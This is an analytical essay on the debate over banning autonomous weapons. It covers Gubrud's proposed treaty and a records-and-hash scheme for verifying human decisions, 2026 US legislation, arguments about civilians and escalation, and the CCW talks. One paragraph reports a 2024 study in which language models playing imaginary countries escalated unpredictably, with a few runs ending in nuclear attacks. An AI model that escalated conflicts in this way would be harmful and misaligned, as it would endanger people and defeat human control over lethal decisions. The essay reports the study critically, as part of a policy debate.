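Gubrud's definition seems better for a treaty, because an inspector could apply it without knowing anyone's intentions. Scharre and Horowitz are right that it is far too broad to serve as a ban by itself. It also leaves out weapons that need only a human "Go", which Gubrud calls "nearly autonomous" and considers easy to convert to full autonomy. A current example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. According to Tan, it can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in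 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its owner chooses to let it act alone. The owner can reverse that choice, perhaps within minutes.

### What the treaty would ban, exempt and regulate

The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann outlined in 2013 would ban states from developing, testing, producing, stockpiling, deploying, transferring or using weapons that can select and engage targets autonomously. An accountable human would have to choose the target and decide to attack it every time a robotic weapon used force, lethal or not.

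Gubrud was more specific in 2015. He would ban "hunter-killer" weapons outright, including the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the cancelled loitering missile. If negotiators had to permit some of these, he wanted strict limits on their numbers and capabilities. He would never allow an autonomous system to search for a general class of target, whether defined by appearance, behaviour or status as a combatant. He would also bar such systems from setting priorities among targets as a situation developed, because he feared that systems able to do this would evolve into "robotic soldiers, lieutenants, and generals".

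Gubrud suggested leaving landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates out of the treaty because other treaties have addressed them. The 2013 paper also mentions proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles, which negotiators could list as merely "automatic". Gubrud considered exempting everything already in service, but preferred a list that describes each permitted class and its limits.

Defences against incoming missiles and shells would also be legal, since people often cannot react in time. In 2012 Gubrud thought the case for them so strong that any credible treaty would have to allow them, even though supervisors had often failed to abort mistaken attacks, with deadly results. He therefore required that such a defence stay switched off until there is warning of an attack, and that it protect only places or vehicles with people in them. It should let a human decide whenever there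 is time, and it must never attack people or automatically fire back at the attacker.

States can draft exemptions like these, as they did in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, engages a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. But as Gubrud noticed, these weapons might count as autonomous, and states exempted them precisely because they find targets well.

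The treaty would require the operator of a remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapon to take one deliberate action to choose between targets and another to accept that what the sensors show really is the target. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and would otherwise have to hold fire. Taken literally, the rule about information is too strict, because even an ordinary thermal image is processed data and hardly any modern weapon could comply.

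The exemptions also partly depart from Gubrud's principle. They would allow a heat-seeking missile but ban the anti-ship missile, although both find their targets after launch and are autonomous by his own test. He acknowledged that this would take "old-fashioned horse trading", and that drawing a line somewhere mattered more than where it was drawn. His complaint that the Pentagon's line is fuzzy therefore applies to his list as well. However, if the list were in a treaty, no single government could quietly reinterpret it.

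### Proving that a human decided

A remotely operated drone may need only new software to become autonomous, and inspectors cannot realistically prove that no such software exists. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a human had ordered it.

The operator's console would record what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and perhaps a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and commander would each have an identifying code, possibly on a physical key needed to operate the weapon. The government would keep this record. A sealed "glass box", so called because its design would be public, would compute a hash of the last part of the record, ending with the order to attack. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code. The box would store the hash with the time of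 the order.

Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect these hashes and times. They would learn nothing about tactics, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. If they later suspected an illegal attack, they could ask the government for the record, possibly in encrypted form, and recompute its hash. A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the attack. A second box on the weapon would log the moment of firing and receive the console's code over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the console issued its order, the order did not cause the shot.

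This is an ingenious answer to the claim that nobody could verify a ban, but the evidence it provides is limited. The authors admit that it is difficult to show that a particular person gave the command. The record also cannot show whether the operator thought about the decision or just approved whatever the computer suggested. The weapon's box would detect the launch of a missile, but not the missile's later choice of ship. An attack with the anti-ship missile would therefore produce valid records, so the treaty would have to ban that missile by name.

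In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann proposed verifying a ban through records, routine inspections and national intelligence. They claimed only that states would find cheating too risky for an uncertain military gain, not that every violation would be caught. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) still defends secure records, and counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft. The number of weapons has become a serious obstacle, because the 2013 plan would register every remotely operated weapon and inspect its box from time to time, and Ukraine alone now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

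### The definitions proposed in 2026

President Trump's order to update the Directive has reopened the question of what "selected" means. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one under the brigade's original order, or who would be responsible if they hit something else. Tan wants the Pentagon to settle such cases within its existing categories, while Gubrud's rule would require a person to decide again.

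CSIS would extend the definition beyond drones and missiles to any "agent", including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is close to Gubrud's old worry about soldiers acting on machine-generated orders, but CSIS wants the new definition as part of a push to field such software sooner. The definition would also not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, because the person still makes the final choice.

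Several bills in Congress address the same problem. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* calls a weapon autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, whereas the Directive's definition uses "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" would make every homing missile autonomous, as Gubrud proposed. But the bill also keeps a semi-autonomous category for weapons that identify and track targets by themselves, so many weapons would fit both definitions. Those weapons would generally need senior review, because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they cannot function as autonomous ones.

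Schiff's bill makes a named commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". Because it covers whole classes, a commander can take responsibility in advance, which Gubrud called a pretense. The bill also requires records of target data, the system's logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for later review. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would have an outside body hold a seal on such records, but the bill does not.

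The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, finally defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it bases the levels on danger rather than on what a person must decide. Level 1 means that a weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and Level 2 means a moderate to high risk. The bill also makes an exception for weapons that no one continuously monitors, if the secretary of defense finds them safer and more reliable than supervised ones and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. Gubrud's principle rules out that exception, since it requires a human decision even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence act largely follows this bill.

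Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act sounds closest to Gubrud's position. It would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). Its effect would depend largely on whether a commander could authorise a whole mission at once. A bipartisan bill introduced by three House members in July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Oversight alone would meet this requirement, so a weapon could still choose its own targets. But for the first five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This is a workable version of the rule that Gubrud and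 Altmann made too strict in 2013.

Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable" but does not define human control. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that picked its own targets would meet that definition as long as someone could watch what it did and correct it, even if the correction came after the first strike.

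## The case for an international ban and the objections to it

Gubrud wanted the same ban as Human Rights Watch but thought the danger to civilians was the wrong reason for it, because a permanent ban needs one that still applies once the machines work well. If clumsy machines were the real worry, Gubrud wrote in 2012, the answer would be to regulate them and deploy them slowly "until the technology can be perfected".

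He also laid out the opposing case. If an army plans to drop a 500-pound bomb on a building that may have civilians inside, a robot that went in and attacked only people carrying weapons, or one particular person, would probably kill fewer bystanders, even if it made mistakes. A remotely operated robot might do better still, but radio links fail, and a very small robot may not send back a clear enough picture for an operator to judge. A homing missile that turns away when it detects people near its target looks like an improvement under the law of war, yet "the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill". A computer might even be able to assess proportionality, since commanders have little besides past cases to go on when judging what is "excessive", and a programmer could put those cases in a database.

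### Would the weapons spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this possibility to argue for developing the weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) he pointed out that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and feels no fear or desire for revenge. He contrasted this with a US Army mental health survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin was describing machines that did not exist yet, and he supported a moratorium while researchers found out whether they could be built.

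The philosopher Vincent Müller went further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He expected the weapons to reduce suffering in war overall, and thought governments could handle the remaining accidents much as they handle those involving other dangerous products, with technical standards and liability for makers and users.

Gubrud had already answered a popular version of this argument in ICRAC's *Foust's case for killer robots engaged*, a 2013 reply to the blogger Joshua Foust. He said that for "the immediate future" artificial intelligence could not come close to human judgment in combat. Foust had suggested that investigators could plug in a black box to explain a robot's bad decision, and hold programmers responsible for the bug. Gubrud thought investigators would usually find that the weapon had met a situation nobody had anticipated, which is how most software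 fails.

The first of these replies will stop holding as machines improve, so by Gubrud's own reasoning it cannot support a permanent ban. The second will hold for longer, because even a very good machine will sometimes meet something new. In 2012 Gubrud also replied that commanders who overrate a weapon's precision may use it too much. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. There are no good battlefield figures yet to show whether Arkin or Gubrud is right about this.

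### The danger to peace

Gubrud's main argument would hold even if Arkin were right, because a weapon that spares civilians in each battle could still cause a war. "Stopping killer robots" gives several reasons to expect this.

Gubrud thought that expendable robots would invite provocation, since a government may send one to shadow a rival's warship or test its air defences when it would hesitate to send a crew. He was probably right, but the other side can also destroy a robot without killing anyone, which makes it easier for both governments to avoid escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), where groups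 of national security professionals played through a crisis in which they lost an aircraft. Those who lost a drone retaliated less than those who lost a plane with a crew. Expendable machines may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

Opposing systems may also interact in ways nobody planned. Gubrud's example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced it to a program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, in a nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought these contracts and resold them to each other, more than 27,000 of them in fourteen seconds, and prices collapsed. Each program was doing roughly what its owner intended. (Economists still argue about the cause.)

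The market recovered after the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return, but two hostile armies have no exchange above them that can halt both sides. They also cannot test their systems together beforehand, since, as Gubrud noted, the designers would be "teams in different nations working against each other". Armies could at least forbid their own machines to return fire automatically, as Gubrud's treaty would.

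The last reason is fear of a first strike. If a robotic attack could cripple a country's forces in minutes, its government would have a motive to let its machines respond without waiting for a person, and so would its rival. Anderson and Waxman, the legal scholars whom Gubrud quotes, thought a ban would not solve this, because unscrupulous governments would ignore it, leaving the others exposed. Their objection is serious, especially if states could not detect cheating in time.

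Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, tested some of these ideas in a war game, which they described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted for the United States, its Asian allies and their adversaries in an imagined future where autonomous systems were common. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. This makes Gubrud's scenario more believable, but a single game with invented weapons cannot show how likely it is.

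In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested AI decision-makers rather than weapons. In each simulation, one language model played eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The models were far weaker than those available in 2026, and no people played the same games for comparison. The study is mostly relevant to Gubrud's wider fear that armies will hand over their planning to machines as well as their decisions to fire.

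Gubrud also worried about how such wars would end. People stop fighting when they decide that they have lost too much or were wrong to start. He doubted that anyone would know how to program this judgment into a machine, or would want to, since they would have to include the possibility that their own side might back down. Leaders could still order their robots to stop, but he expected them to become more timid about switching off the systems that guarded them from the enemy's systems.

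Together, these arguments make a good case for keeping autonomous weapons away from tense borders and out of crises. They are weaker against using a drone to hunt tanks in a war already under way, because there is no longer a peace to endanger. Gubrud thought narrower limits would fail because armies would relax them as soon as their robots had to fight other robots. The case for a total ban depends heavily on this political forecast.

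### Does the law already condemn them?

In 2014 Gubrud also argued that the law, through the Martens Clause, already condemns letting a machine decide to kill, because doing so offends against humanity and the public conscience. He said a new treaty would only make this explicit.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, rejected this kind of argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He distinguished between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular use of it is unlawful, two questions that campaigners often conflate. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could ever aim it at a military target, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. A robot that cannot recognise civilians would be illegal to use in a city but might be legal in a stretch of desert or ocean with no civilians. Schmitt also thought the Martens Clause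 applies where treaties leave gaps, and he saw no gap here because treaties already regulate attacks and weapons in detail.

Lawyers have long disagreed about the Martens clause. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But in the same opinion the court could not say whether using nuclear weapons would always be illegal, even though few weapons are harder to reconcile with the principles of humanity. One dissenting judge, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, thought the clause was enough to prohibit their use.

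Schmitt seems right that the clause does not ban autonomous weapons by itself, but he is less convincing when he says there is no gap. The drafters of existing treaties assumed that people would make the decisions in an attack, so they had no need to specify whether a machine may. The clause is more useful as a reason to negotiate. Many people's revulsion at the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers helped bring about the 1995 treaty banning blinding laser weapons, but the ban was not clear until states agreed to that treaty.

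Russia's position today is close to Schmitt's. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that existing law fully applies and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Arkin makes the same argument, but he supports a moratorium and Russia does not.

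### The public conscience

If public conscience has legal weight, public opinion needs to be measured. For American opinion, Gubrud relied on a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. About 55% were opposed, including 39% strongly opposed, and 26% were in favour. Most of the rest were unsure.

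Horowitz thought such questions measured opinion "in a vacuum". In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he randomly assigned Americans different versions of the question. Support was considerably higher among those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops.

This doesn't prove that the original opposition was shallow. People's answers about torture also change if the question includes a ticking bomb, and few would conclude that the public conscience has no view on torture. But the finding is still a problem for Gubrud, because an arms race creates the two conditions that weakened opposition in Horowitz's experiments. Public opposition may therefore be weakest during an arms race, when Gubrud most needs it.

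Opposition extends beyond the United States. The Campaign commissioned Ipsos to survey people in 28 countries, and in results published in February 2021, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. In a similar survey two years earlier, 61% were also opposed. About two thirds of the opponents said they objected because machines should not be allowed to kill, which is much closer to Gubrud's objection than to the worry about mistakes. Like Carpenter, however, Ipsos did not ask people what they would give up for a ban.

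### The talks from 2014 to 2026

Gubrud did not expect the Geneva talks to produce a ban soon without heavy public pressure, and so far they have not produced one. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the CCW's members set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 that group agreed on eleven non-binding principles. At their 2021 review conference, members could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

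Two years later they asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States would write down what an agreement might contain before deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025 a group of 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from this draft, and a year later more than 70 supported doing so.

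The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch says in the United Nations transcript that the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, requires human judgment and control, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed to it. That is every member of the CCW, and because the group works by consensus, their agreement means that none of them objected.

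Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The head of the Campaign (now called Stop Killer Robots) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and with that reservation the agreed wording on control commits a government to very little.

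At the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, but the proposal failed. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

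In New York, by contrast, most states have backed non-binding resolutions on the subject. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted in favour in 2023 and 161 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 in 2025, and the number rose to 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations".

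Support in the committee was about as high in 2023 as in 2026, but it has not advanced the talks in Geneva, where a single government can block an agreement. Gubrud's forecast was correct, but his remedy now looks doubtful because public pressure, which might change American policy, is much less likely to change Russia's.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might stigmatise the weapons and protect some civilians. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both those treaties, and a ban without them would do little to reduce the danger of war between major powers, which was Gubrud's main reason for wanting a ban. Russia has already told the other CCW members that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

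The Geneva talks have also moved away from the ban Gubrud wanted. States have mostly discussed prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulating the rest. Gubrud warned in 2012 that arguments about distinction and proportionality would lead to regulation, and they have led the talks in that direction, in a forum devoted to the law of war.

### Autonomous weapons in current wars

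"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said at the November conference. The pace is disputed. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely deployed.

The best-known early case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the weapon could attack without a data link to its operator. It did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets by themselves or killed anyone.

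The war in Ukraine is better evidence of why armies want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links of remotely piloted drones, often in the last part of the flight, so engineers developed software that keeps a drone flying towards a target after the pilot has locked on to it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A person still picks the target, so the drone would generally be semi-autonomous under the Directive. But it is a fairly small step from software that can follow a tank without a pilot to software that can also find one.

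Countries are in an arms race over autonomous weapons, and Gubrud was right that competition would push decisions towards machines. He expected the pressure to come from fear of a first strike, but it has come more from jamming in a long war that was already under way. Drones have also made provocation easier. In September 2025 around twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland, and neither side escalated. Those drones were not known to be choosing their own targets, and there is still no public case of two autonomous systems starting a fight that no human intended.
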